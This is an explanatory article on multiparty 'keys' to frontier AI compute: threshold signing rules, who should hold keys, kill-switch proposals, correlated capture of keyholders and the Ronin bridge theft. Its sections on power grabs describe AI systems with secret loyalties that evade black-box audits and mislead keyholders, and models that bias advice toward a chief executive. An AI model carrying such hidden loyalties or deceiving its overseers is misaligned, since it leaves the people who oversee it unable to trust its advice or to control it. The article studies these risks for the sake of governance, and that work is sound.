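# Choosing who holds the keys to frontier AI compute

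## What does it mean to hold a key to AI compute?

Multiparty control of AI compute is a proposed safeguard under which the largest clusters of AI chips would run certain work only after several separate parties had approved it. Each party's key would in practice be a cryptographic signature that the chips can check, and a job would start once enough keyholders had signed. The scheme is meant to keep any one person, company or government from using the most capable AI alone, above all for a power grab, in which one person or a small group illegitimately seizes or entrenches power. Nobody operates such a scheme today. Who should hold the keys is an open question, and the abuses the scheme could prevent depend on who holds them.

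### Why the chips

Developers make AI out of data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialized chips that companies use to train and run the most capable models. Training is the long computation that produces a model. Inference is running the finished model, and many copies can run at once. Someone who wants a million copies of the strongest model working for them needs the chips as much as someone who wants to train a new one.

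The idea of sharing keys to AI chips comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They explain that compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models because chips are physical objects, while the others are easy to copy. A cluster of thousands of chips draws enough electricity to be noticeable, its owner can shut users out, and an inspector can measure how much computing it does. The supply chain also depends on very few firms. ASML alone builds the lithography machines, TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers,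 with the nuclear trade, where each controlled good has between 6 and 59. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owning company.

Holding the keys to the big clusters gives control over the strongest AI used at scale, but over little other AI. Sastry and colleagues warn that specialized models trained on little compute can be dangerous, and that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Small sites are also hard to find. Satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites might miss smaller ones.

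### The shared start switch

In little more than a page of a long paper, Sastry and colleagues imagine dividing control of a metaphorical "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. An operator would submit a job, each party would review it and sign or decline, and modified chips would begin processing only when every required signature was present. The paper suggests that within one country the parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, but it offers no rule for choosing among them. Its nineteen authors called the scheme speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and they disagreed about which of their enforcement ideas, if any, were desirable.

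The precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon unusable until more than one authorized person has taken part in releasing it. Compute keys are most similar to it in their mechanism. American launch officers who turn their keys together carry out a president's order without being asked whether it is wise. Compute keyholders would have to judge the order itself, which is a much more political job and needs a different sort of person.

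Sastry and colleagues also raise the main objection to their own idea. The shared switch can be seen as spreading power, because no lone actor can launch something with huge consequences for everybody else, but also as giving enormous power to every party with a veto. They point to well-meant efforts that gave many stakeholders a veto and ended up blocking desirable projects, including some that served the goals behind the vetoes. The objection is strongest against the version they describe, in which *all* parties must sign, because the most stubborn or most easily bribed keyholder can demand something in return for signing.

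Engineering work on multiparty signing has hardly begun, and no prototype exists. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty hardware controls on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Ansari put multiparty signing in the lowest category, which is for concepts without a clear path to implementation. The open problems Ansari lists include how to manage the keys, how to select the signatories, what to do when one fails to answer, and how much delay the approvals would add. Ansari rated hardware off-switches, a related control, one step higher, as plausible but without working prototypes. For controls of this kind, Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years for development, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On that estimate, work started today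 would take until 2032 at the earliest.

In the year's other taxonomy, Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of the proposals would have an authority approve training runs in advance, and four include kill switches. Multiparty signing is not among their categories.

A cruder version could come sooner, since data-center software can enforce rules of this kind without new chips. Sastry and colleagues note that many cloud providers already run something similar. But whoever administers the software can rewrite it, so a software lock restrains outsiders much better than it restrains the operator, or a government with soldiers in the operator's building.

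### Three keys out of five

Approval need not be unanimous. Under an "*m*-of-*n*" rule, the job runs when any *m* of the *n* keyholders sign, and *m* is called the threshold. With five keyholders and a threshold of three, any of ten different trios can start the job. Any three keyholders can also prevent it by refusing, because the remaining two are too few to approve it. A group large enough to prevent approval this way is called a blocking group, and it needs at least *n* − *m* + 1 members.

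| Rule | Keys that run the job | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

Capturing a keyholder means gaining control of their decisions by appointment, money, threats, deception or shared interest. Under an m-of-n rule, someone must capture *m* keyholders to misuse the cluster, or *n* − *m* + 1 to paralyze it. These two numbers add up to *n* + 1, which is six in each row of the table. Raising the threshold by one means that misuse requires capturing one more keyholder and paralysis one fewer. Adding keyholders can raise both numbers, provided the new keyholders are not captured along with the old ones.

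A keyholder who doesn't respond has the same effect as one who refuses. Under a 3-of-5 rule, work continues even if two keyholders are ill, offline or bankrupt. Under 5-of-5, one lost key halts everything, which is why Ansari's question about the signatory who fails to answer matters in practice.

A rule that only counts signatures treats all keyholders alike. Designers may not want that, so they can add conditions. Suppose three of the five keyholders are domestic and two are foreign, and a job needs three signatures, including at least one from a foreign keyholder. Nine of the ten possible trios can still approve a job. The all-domestic trio, presumably the easiest for a national government to assemble, cannot. But the two foreign keyholders can now block any job by refusing together, whereas without the condition blocking would take three refusals.

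### Starting and stopping

A power to start work and a power to stop it differ in what happens when nobody acts. Suppose the organizers of a coup arrest three of the five keyholders but cannot make them sign. If the keys are needed to start work, the cluster cannot take on a new job. If the five instead vote on emergency shutdowns, with three votes needed to order one, the cluster keeps running for whoever controls the building.

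*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip, each of which enables its piece of the logic only if it has recently received authorization. The design uses this "deadman's switch" because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that sit in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. Holding the key to such a chip means having the power to keep authorizing it. The holder can stop the chip by refusing to renew, though a job already under way may run until its current authorization lapses.

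Most of what politicians called an AI "kill switch" in 2026 is different from a key to AI compute. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines the term as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event. Such a switch can act at many levels, from a building's power supply to a single user's network address, and can disconnect one chip or shut down a whole data center. Each level has an "intervention owner", the party with the technical ability to carry out a shutdown, which may not be the AI's developer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) covers both a commercial product that blocks a misbehaving software agent's credentials and a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security for chips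 that would not run without an operating license.

Most government proposals would give the decision to one office. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after consulting two other officials. In Britain, a clause tabled by the Labour MP Alex Sobel, UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would allow regulations empowering a single minister to order the shutdown of data centers or of AI systems in them. The minister would report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could give relief afterwards. The British government rejected the kill-switch idea in September 2026, arguing that a block inside Britain would do little while the same systems remained available or under development elsewhere, according to a BBC report excerpted in Slashdot's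 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). California has not settled who would decide. Under the order in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), experts were asked to advise on a switch for frontier models. An independent organization would regularly check that the switch works, but that role would not give it a say in whether to use it. One department has already done without a purpose-built switch. In June 2026, an export-control order from the U.S. Commerce Department amounted to a global shutdown of Anthropic's two newest models, as Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) recounts.

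Frazier and Klaassen (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers for leaving unclear who can shut down which AI systems, and when. A minister with sole power to stop AI can also halt everyone else's systems and leave the government's own running, so that power offers no protection against a power grab by the minister and might even help with one. The sponsors, however, are concerned about an AI system causing harm that nobody intended, and in that case one office that can act within the hour has an obvious advantage over five that must first agree. Stop powers could also be shared. Ansari mentions suggestions that several independent jurisdictions would have to agree before anyone disabled chips remotely, but adds that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

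### One job or every chip

Keyholders might approve each job separately, or they might approve the continued running of all chips together, as in the programmer Vitalik Buterin's proposal for weekly signatures. If they approve all chips together, they don't need to understand any particular job and can't favor some users over others. But they can then refuse only by turning off all the world's frontier compute, including for customers and hospitals, and a usurper could reasonably bet that they would not dare.

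Job-by-job approval lets keyholders refuse one dangerous request without blocking the rest. This looks manageable for training, since Belfield wrote in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. But no committee could sign every inference request that a popular model answers in a day. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that authorities instead sign a whole type of work as "safe", such as inference on a specific model with specific safeguards, which chips could then run without a further license. Only users who wanted to run arbitrary computations, mostly developers, would have to apply for one. Keyholders would then approve configurations instead of individual requests, and their power would lie mainly in deciding which configurations to allow and which changes count as a new one. For example, a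 government that wanted to run the same model without its safeguards would need separate approval.

### What a keyholder must be told

A keyholder's signature is worth little if the keyholder cannot tell what the compute job is. Officials with the power to order a stop are responding to an actual incident, and Feldgoise and colleagues suggest they ask where it comes from, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. A keyholder who authorizes a job to start has to judge it before it runs, using a description supplied by the party that wants to run it.

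Machines could check part of the description. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out a scheme in which an operator loading a job onto a cluster would declare whether it is training or inference, and where the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and the usage data will be stored. Special hardware might also let a developer prove, without handing over the model, that a safety test had produced a certain result or that total compute had stayed under a limit. Ansari judges that this still needs research before regulators could rely on it for AI chips. An operator could also cheat by mixing in chips that lack the logging hardware and passing data through them unrecorded.

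These declarations leave out the facts that matter most in a power grab. A job described as inference on a particular model can be planning a coup or answering customer complaints. So keyholders would also want to know who is requesting the job, how many copies will run and for how long, who will give the model its instructions, and whether it will still refuse illegal ones. Much of this is commercially sensitive, and some of it may be a military secret. Sastry and colleagues accept that keyholders need to know the relevant features of a job, but conclude that their access to information would need very careful limits. They hope that zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it, could ease this conflict. That might work for the size of a training run or the identity of a model. To judge a job's purpose, keyholders would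 have to question the people requesting it, and be free to refuse if the answers were poor.

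## Which power grabs can a given set of keyholders block?

To recognize a power grab in a job request, a keyholder has to know how AI could help with one. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, among other things. Every ruler so far, dictators included, has needed other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign or talk to the press, and workers can strike. If AI systems can do all these people's jobs, someone who wants to seize power no longer needs their cooperation. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes the same point about governments, where automating key functions could reduce the human support a usurper needs.

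The number of such AI workers someone can run depends on compute. Davidson and colleagues combine a forecast that the largest AI company will have about 10²³ operations per second by 2030 with estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI becomes as efficient as the brain, that company could run between one million and ten billion human-level workers around the clock.

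A coup can also succeed with few soldiers. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *46* (2025), Davidson explains this with a thesis from Naunihal Singh's book on military coups. Officers want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side, so a plotter who convinces them that the coup has already succeeded has mostly won. Davidson thinks controlling a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the other systems did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up".

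### Loyal AI, secretly loyal AI and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues describe three conditions that would make such a coup easier. Under *singular loyalty*, the AI systems that have replaced soldiers, officials or engineers obey a single leader. A president could demand this openly, arguing that military robots should obey their commander-in-chief. With *secret loyalty*, an AI system appears to serve an institution while it works for somebody else. A company's chief executive could order its AI research systems to build such a loyalty into the next generation of AI. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until some of these systems controlled weapons. *Exclusive access* means a few people have much stronger AI than everyone else.

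A mild form of exclusive access already exists. Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release publicly. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a model like this would let a plotter cause targeted disruption with a smaller coalition.

There is also weak evidence that AI models can favor a boss without being asked to. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models how much of a company's planned investment to cut, and told them to be objective. The models had the same facts about the investment each time, but reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the cut could secure a bonus the chief executive was about to miss, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting 8.1 percentage points more of the budget than when the bonus was already safe. For models reporting to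 the auditor, the increase was 4.3 points. The difference between these increases is small and only borderline significant, five of the eight models accounted for the effect, and newer models have since replaced those tested. Biasing business advice is also very different from helping with a coup, but the result suggests that an organization could end up with AI that favors its leader even if nobody planned it.

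Compute keys would probably help most against exclusive access, because keyholders can see a request for enough chips to run millions of copies of the strongest model. They could act earlier against singular loyalty, by refusing to approve the training or use of a model that obeys one person's illegal orders. They can do little against secret loyalty, because the model would look normal to them.

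### Who would attempt it

Davidson told AXRP that a head of government and a company chief have different advantages in seizing power. A head of government can openly push for loyal AI, claiming legitimate authority at each step, but would have to intervene heavily in a company's work to get exclusive access to its best models. A company chief has that access by default, but has to hide the AI's loyalty from employees, auditors and the military, perhaps for years, because nobody would knowingly let a company's AI command the army on its chief's behalf. If anyone has kept a copy of the model, a better test could reveal the hidden loyalty long afterwards.

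A president and an AI company are more dangerous together than either is alone, because each can do something the other can't. The president can order the armed forces to use the company's AI, and the company can supply a version without safeguards.

The analysis also needs to cover two other cases. A whole state, acting through its lawful institutions, may use AI to dominate other countries. The keyholders may also use their keys to take power for themselves. They don't need to capture anyone, because the scheme has already given them control of the cluster.

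### Counting the keys

Under an *m*-of-*n* rule, keyholders can block a power grab that needs the cluster only if the people behind it hold or capture fewer than *m* keys. Captured keys include those of keyholders who sign because they were lied to about the job's purpose.

Two possible sets of keyholders each have five members and a threshold of three. Set A consists of the developer, the executive (the head of government's office), a regulator, a court and an auditor, all in one country. In Set B, an allied state and a panel of citizens from the home country replace the regulator and the auditor.

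| Who attempts the grab | Keys in Set A | Keys in Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Company chief who has captured the regulator and the auditor | 3, succeeds | 1, blocked |
| Head of government who has captured the court and the regulator | 3, succeeds | 2, blocked |
| Head of government and company chief together, with the court and the regulator captured | 4, succeeds | 3, succeeds |
| State seeking dominance abroad, with every domestic keyholder willing | 5, succeeds | 4, succeeds |
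| Any three keyholders acting for themselves | 3, succeeds | 3, succeeds |

Set B does better in the top two rows because its regulator and auditor hold no keys, so capturing them gains nothing. This is an advantage only if the foreign ally and the citizens are harder to capture than the bodies they replace, since a plotter would find out who holds the keys and target them. In both sets, a head of government needs two keys besides the executive's own. In Set A, the same government could capture the regulator, the court and the auditor. In Set B, a head of government who has the court must still win over the company, the foreign ally or the citizens.

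The developer may be the easiest of these to win over. Davidson told AXRP that if several AI companies compete, each could be in a weak position when the executive demands a model without guardrails. Once the developer joins, Set B fails even if the ally and the citizens both refuse. Raising the threshold to four would stop this plot in Set B, but not in Set A, where the plotters hold four keys. The higher threshold would also let any two keyholders halt all work.

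The number of keys needed to run a job limits a power grab only while the rules stay the same. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that designers could let anyone from a chip's owner to a quorum of states set and update its rules. If a head of government can change the rules alone, the number of keyholders hardly matters, because that person can reduce the required approvals to one. Changing the rules must therefore require at least as many approvals as running the most dangerous job.

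A determined leader might also ignore the rules and send soldiers. Davidson and colleagues concede that someone on the way to power could remove many of the safeguards they recommend. They still expect safeguards to help, partly because many potential usurpers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. A president who already controls all the AI needed for a coup may be tempted to use it, but may never begin if that first requires corrupting a court and then persuading an ally. Those steps would also involve risks that other people could notice.

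### Requiring a foreign signature

Set B's weakness is that three domestic keyholders are enough. A condition on who must sign can fix this. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) shows how to enforce such conditions cryptographically. In one example, a treaty requires two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team to agree before an action can be taken. Additional Russians cannot make up for a missing American. Simmons calls such a scheme "compartmented".

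He also describes ranked schemes, in which some keys count for more than others. Two vice-presidents of a bank, or three senior tellers, might be able to open the vault, and a vice-president could replace a missing teller. A ranked scheme would suit keyholders of unequal standing, but a plotter would also know which keys to target first.

No group in Set A can satisfy the rule "any three, one of them foreign", because Set A has no foreign keyholder. In Set B, the rule means that the ally must always sign. The table compares this rule with the plain threshold and with a compartmented rule that requires two signatures from among the developer, the executive and the court, plus one from the ally or the citizens.

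| Approval rule for Set B | Trios that can approve | Fewest refusals that block | Developer, executive and court | All four domestic keyholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any three | 10 | 3 | Can approve | Can approve |
| Any three, one of them foreign | 6 | 1 (the ally) | Cannot approve | Cannot approve |
| Two of developer, executive and court, plus the ally or the citizens | 6 | 2 | Cannot approve | Can approve |

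Both mixed rules stop a head of government who has the support of the developer and the court. The foreign-signature rule also stops the four domestic keyholders when they all agree, but it lets the ally shut down the cluster alone. Under the compartmented rule, no keyholder can do that, because blocking a job takes two refusals. But the compartmented rule also lets the citizens supply the outside signature, so a country united behind its government can still use the cluster as it likes abroad.

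Adding a second ally as a keyholder would make the foreign-signature rule less strict, since one ally alone could no longer block a job. But a plotter would then need only one of the two allies to sign, and would pick whichever was poorer or more dependent on the plotter's country. No version of the rule helps if the ally is part of the plot, because a head of government, the developer and a compliant ally together hold three keys, one of them foreign.

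### When a country approves its own bid for dominance

Coup plotters have to capture or deceive domestic keyholders, because the keyholders would lose from a coup. But if a state wants to dominate other states, its domestic keyholders may agree willingly. The people harmed live elsewhere, the executive can present the project as defense, and the developer may profit greatly. A court applying domestic law may find nothing illegal. When the keyholders share the state's interest, no one needs to bribe or threaten them, and their independence from one another makes no difference.

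Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling". One option is a public promise that would be embarrassing to break. But they doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. They also warn that a government's intentions can change as dominance becomes achievable. Similarly, a panel of keyholders that sincerely opposes trampling today might change its mind when the military says that victory is possible and the rival is catching up.

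Davidson is more hopeful about countries where power remains divided. He says on AXRP that he thinks the United States is unlikely to take complete control of the world if it avoids a coup. Some of its political coalitions are committed to democracy and trade, and would not want to dominate a country like the United Kingdom. Its AI companies would also compete to sell to foreigners, which would keep prices down, but a dictator could force them all to charge extortionate prices or stop selling.

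*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing a report, suggests that the best way to take over the world may be to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI. If that is right, keys that prevent a coup at home also protect people abroad. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a country could use superhuman AI to shut down every rival program by force, but warns that whoever controlled such a system could also carry out a "snap coup", for example through a backdoor that an engineer had inserted. Domestic keyholders therefore have a selfish reason to be careful about approving such a system, since it could be used against their own government.

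But these arguments give foreigners much less protection than a key would. Davidson's reasoning applies better to friendly countries than to hostile ones, and it depends on domestic politics that outsiders cannot influence. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that AI could protect a country against nuclear retaliation, so complete dominance may be impossible. They add that rivals who merely fear such dominance might start a war to prevent it. A foreign keyholder whom these rivals trust could reassure them in a way that five domestic keyholders could not.

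### What no set of keyholders can stop

Even five honest keyholders in five countries would not block some power grabs, because they would never see a job they had reason to refuse.

The most ordinary way around keyholders is to misuse work they have approved. Davidson and colleagues point out that much of what a plotter would ask of AI looks like legal activity. Planning a takeover of institutions can resemble lobbying, and finding weaknesses in software is the first step in both repairing and attacking it. Signs of misuse may emerge only over many sessions. They recommend that AI companies log what their systems do and review the logs together with the users' roles and duties. Keyholders could require this before renewing their approval, but they would then find out about misuse after it had begun.

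Power could also become concentrated without a coup. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, described to Zershaaneh Qureshi a future United States that still holds elections. Parties choose candidates with help from biased AI systems run by big technology companies, voters who no longer have jobs pick whoever offers the best state payments, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. All the computing in this scenario could be lawful commercial work. To prevent this outcome, keyholders would have to judge the effects of whole industries, a task that belongs to legislatures and competition authorities.

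Keys to large clusters also give no control over models that run elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three, even if chips got no faster. The three-year figure is well below the roughly 10,000 chips at which satellites reliably detect a site. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the same problem and adds that some AI chips may sit in sensitive military facilities. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) favors controls on chips and suggests that they could require signatures from N of M "governors", but it too warns that the hardware needed for powerful AI could become "uncomfortably small".

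How much this matters depends on the plot. If a group relies on being far ahead of everyone else, an old model on a hidden cluster won't help it much, because its opponents will have newer ones. But a plot that relies on obedience may not need the best AI. Davidson told AXRP that he expects specialized systems, rather than a company's general model, to control particular drones and robots. These systems could run on chips inside the machines. A president who already had an army of obedient robots would not need a brilliant strategy or a cluster. To block this plot, keyholders would have to refuse while someone was still using frontier compute to develop the robots.

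Loyalties hidden in a model are the hardest problem, because they can exist before the keyholders receive their keys. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports the first test models built with a narrow version of such a loyalty, and auditors who could only query the models had trouble detecting it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which auditors with access to the training data found a related kind of hidden objective, while a team without that access did not. Keyholders could therefore refuse to sign for any model whose training data independent auditors had not examined. But if one project were far ahead of all others, perhaps nobody outside it would be skilled enough to examine the data.

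A secretly loyal model could even corrupt the keyholders' approvals. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such systems could give misleading advice to opponents of the person they serve. Keyholders will probably use AI to assess complicated requests, and if they all use the same company's model, a hidden loyalty in it could lead to all of them being misled. They would be safer with assistants from different developers.

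### Fear of coups as a pretext

A government could exploit these dangers to install overseers of its own. It could make the reasonable-sounding argument that the state must have keys to a company's computers because a company chief with secret control of superhuman AI might overthrow the state. If the government then appoints the regulator, the auditor and the judges, it has created Set A, and whoever leads the government could gain control of a majority of the keys. A company could likewise cite the danger of a tyrannical president to keep the state out altogether.

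Hadshar sees this kind of risk in her own field. She tells Qureshi that measures aimed specifically at power grabs could backfire by making a grab by one actor less likely and by another more likely. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) similarly acknowledges that some tools for verifying what chips are doing could enable far-reaching monitoring and control. It proposes designing these tools to limit the regulator's powers, for example by sharing data only when a chip owner volunteers to prove something. That would reassure honest companies, but a company chief planning a coup would not volunteer.

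The better reply is that leaving things alone also favors somebody, namely the people who already control the compute. Davidson tells AXRP that very little now constrains AI companies, and that no explicit check would stop a government from demanding models without guardrails. Anyone can also expose a pretext by applying the counting test to the person proposing the scheme. A plan that takes keys away from the company chief but lets the head of government appoint or dismiss three of five keyholders only changes who can seize power.

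Davidson and colleagues think that powerful people might accept keyholders who could block them from seizing power, because nobody knows yet who will be in a position to do so, and even a powerful leader has reason to fear that it will be somebody else. A president or company chief who already has a commanding lead in AI has much less reason to agree, so the parties would have to settle who holds the keys before anyone gains such a lead.

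## How likely is it that several keyholders are captured together?

How hard it is for a plotter to capture enough keyholders depends largely on whether one move can capture several of them. If five officials each hold a key but one minister can dismiss them all at once, the plotter needs only the minister. This is called correlated capture, and it means that the number of keyholders overstates the protection.

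### Five keys and one bad event

Suppose a scheme has five keyholders and a threshold of three, and each keyholder has a 10% chance of being captured at some point in the scheme's life. If the captures are independent, the chance that three or more keyholders fall is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or about 0.9%. The three terms cover the capture of exactly three, exactly four and all five keyholders.

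Each keyholder's risk could still be 10%, but with half of it coming from a single event that captures all five at once, such as an emergency decree or a flaw in a device they all use. That event would have a 5% chance of happening. Separate captures of three or more keyholders would add only about 0.1 percentage points, bringing the total risk to the scheme to 5.1%. This is six times as high as before, although no single keyholder is easier to capture.

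Adding keyholders barely helps if a single event could capture them all. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the chance that enough are captured falls to about 0.09% if captures are independent, a tenth of what it was. With the common event included, it falls only to 5.0%, and even ninety keyholders could not bring it lower.

| Share of each keyholder's 10% risk that comes from the common event | 3-of-5 captured | 5-of-9 captured |
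|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| A tenth | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| A quarter | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Half | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

If there are five keyholders and half of each one's risk of capture comes from shared causes, adding four more keyholders lowers the chance that several are captured together by a tenth of a percentage point. Cutting the shared half to a quarter lowers it by more than two points. Removing shared causes therefore matters more than adding keyholders, unless the keyholders already have almost nothing in common.

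The percentages are invented, since nobody has data on how often plotters capture such keyholders. The contrast is greater if capture is rarer than 10% and fades if it is much more common. If each keyholder has a 30% chance of being captured, the chance that at least three of five are captured is 16% when they are independent and 19% when half the risk is shared, because keyholders that weak will often be captured separately anyway.

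The result depends most on how many keyholders the event reaches. If it captures only three of the five, the total is 5.3%, about as bad as when it captures everyone. If it captures two, the total drops to 1.8%, since the plotter must still get a third key some other way. So designers have to keep each shared cause from reaching enough keyholders to meet the threshold, but they don't have to eliminate every shared cause, which would be impossible.

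Even the figure based on independent captures is probably too optimistic. It is calculated as if captures were accidents, but a plotter who already has two keys has a strong reason to spend heavily on getting the third.

Reliability engineers have dealt with this problem, which they call common-cause failure, for decades. A nuclear plant may have several backup pumps, for example, but one badly written maintenance manual can disable all of them. The calculation above is a version of the engineers' "beta-factor" model, in which a fraction, beta, of each component's failures comes from a cause that disables the whole group. More detailed models estimate separately how often one cause disables two components, three, or more. The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, looks for groups of components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and warns that estimates of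 common-cause failure are uncertain and can overstate the risk. Estimates for keyholders could have the same problem, because a decree addressed to all five might capture only the two most timid.

### Why a bigger jury isn't always a better one

The same arithmetic applies to juries. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Keyholders who receive a disguised request are in a similar position, because the right answer is to refuse and each of them may miss it.

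The problem is the independence assumption, which Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call "notoriously violated". Secret ballots don't fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that people who never speak to each other still make correlated mistakes if they have seen the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noisy room. One person's error then makes it more likely that the others have been misled too.

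Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a more modest theorem for voters of this kind. Larger groups still do better than small ones, but only up to a ceiling, which is roughly the chance that the facts everyone shares point the right way. In the keyholder example, the corresponding limit is a floor, the 5% risk that no number of extra keys can remove. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows that a large group can escape such a ceiling when the average covariance between voters, a measure of how far their votes move together, becomes small as the group grows. A new keyholder therefore helps most by having little in common with the existing ones.

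### One appointer, one paymaster, one legal system

A person who appoints several keyholders can capture them without bribes or threats by choosing people who already agree. This can take years if the appointer waits for vacancies, or a few weeks if a government packs a court or dismisses a board.

Financial pressure is harder to notice. A legislature can punish a regulator for refusing to sign by cutting its budget in an ordinary vote, without giving the reason. A developer might also gain influence over three keyholders at once if it hired the auditor, sponsored the university that nominates the technical expert, and donated to the charity that holds the third key, though each payment would look innocent by itself.

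The legal system has the widest reach. Everyone in a country is subject to its court orders, secrecy orders, emergency decrees and police. All five keyholders in Set A from the previous section are in one country, so its legal system can reach every key. Storing a domestic keyholder's signing device abroad would not help much, since the police can still arrest the person who knows how to use it. Only a keyholder who lives under another country's law is out of reach.

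Most of these causes can also stop a scheme from working. In a 3-of-5 scheme, it takes three keyholders to block use of the keys, the same number as to misuse them, so the figures in the table also apply to the chance of losing enough keyholders at once.

### Nine keys and one company

Cryptocurrency firms have used shared keys for years, and thieves have attacked them repeatedly. These keys protect money and the attackers are outsiders, so the cases tell us little about judges or allied governments. But they do show how signers who seem independent can share a single point of failure.

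Ronin is a blockchain run by the game company Sky Mavis. Its "bridge", which moves cryptocurrency to and from another blockchain, held users' deposits and released them only when five of nine computers called validators had signed. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine, one short of the threshold, so a break-in at the company should not have been enough to release the deposits.

In November 2021 Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked for help from Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran another validator. Axie DAO gave the company permission to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended the next month, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March 2022 attackers tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators. They then used the old permission to obtain the fifth signature, according to Ronin's official postmortem,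 *Back to Building*. They took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of a dollar-linked currency in two transactions. The company found out six days later, when a user complained that they couldn't withdraw money. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group.

Ronin nominally required signatures from five of nine keyholders, but the company could provide all five, and so could anyone who broke into it. Even without the forgotten permission, the arrangement was weaker than it looked. Suppose each of nine keyholders has a 10% risk of capture, and for four of them half of that risk comes from a single event that would capture all four. The chance of losing at least five keys is about 2.1%, more than twenty times what it would be if all the risks were independent, because an attacker who gets the four needs only one of the remaining five.

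Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) named the small number of validators as the root cause. The company raised the threshold to eight and planned to expand to 21 validators within three months and eventually to more than 100. More validators help if other people run them, but if Sky Mavis had run eleven of 21 and the threshold had been eleven, the same break-in would have succeeded without anyone else's signature. The higher threshold addresses the weakness more directly, since an attacker with four keys would still need four more, but it also lets two failed validators stop every withdrawal. Ronin had originally settled for a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network, which shows how unreliable keyholders push designers toward lower thresholds.

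### Three signers and one screen

Whoever supplies the facts about a request can capture keyholders without touching their keys. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that dependence on shared evidence is normal in courtrooms and common on expert panels. If that evidence is misleading, adding more jurors cannot correct for it.

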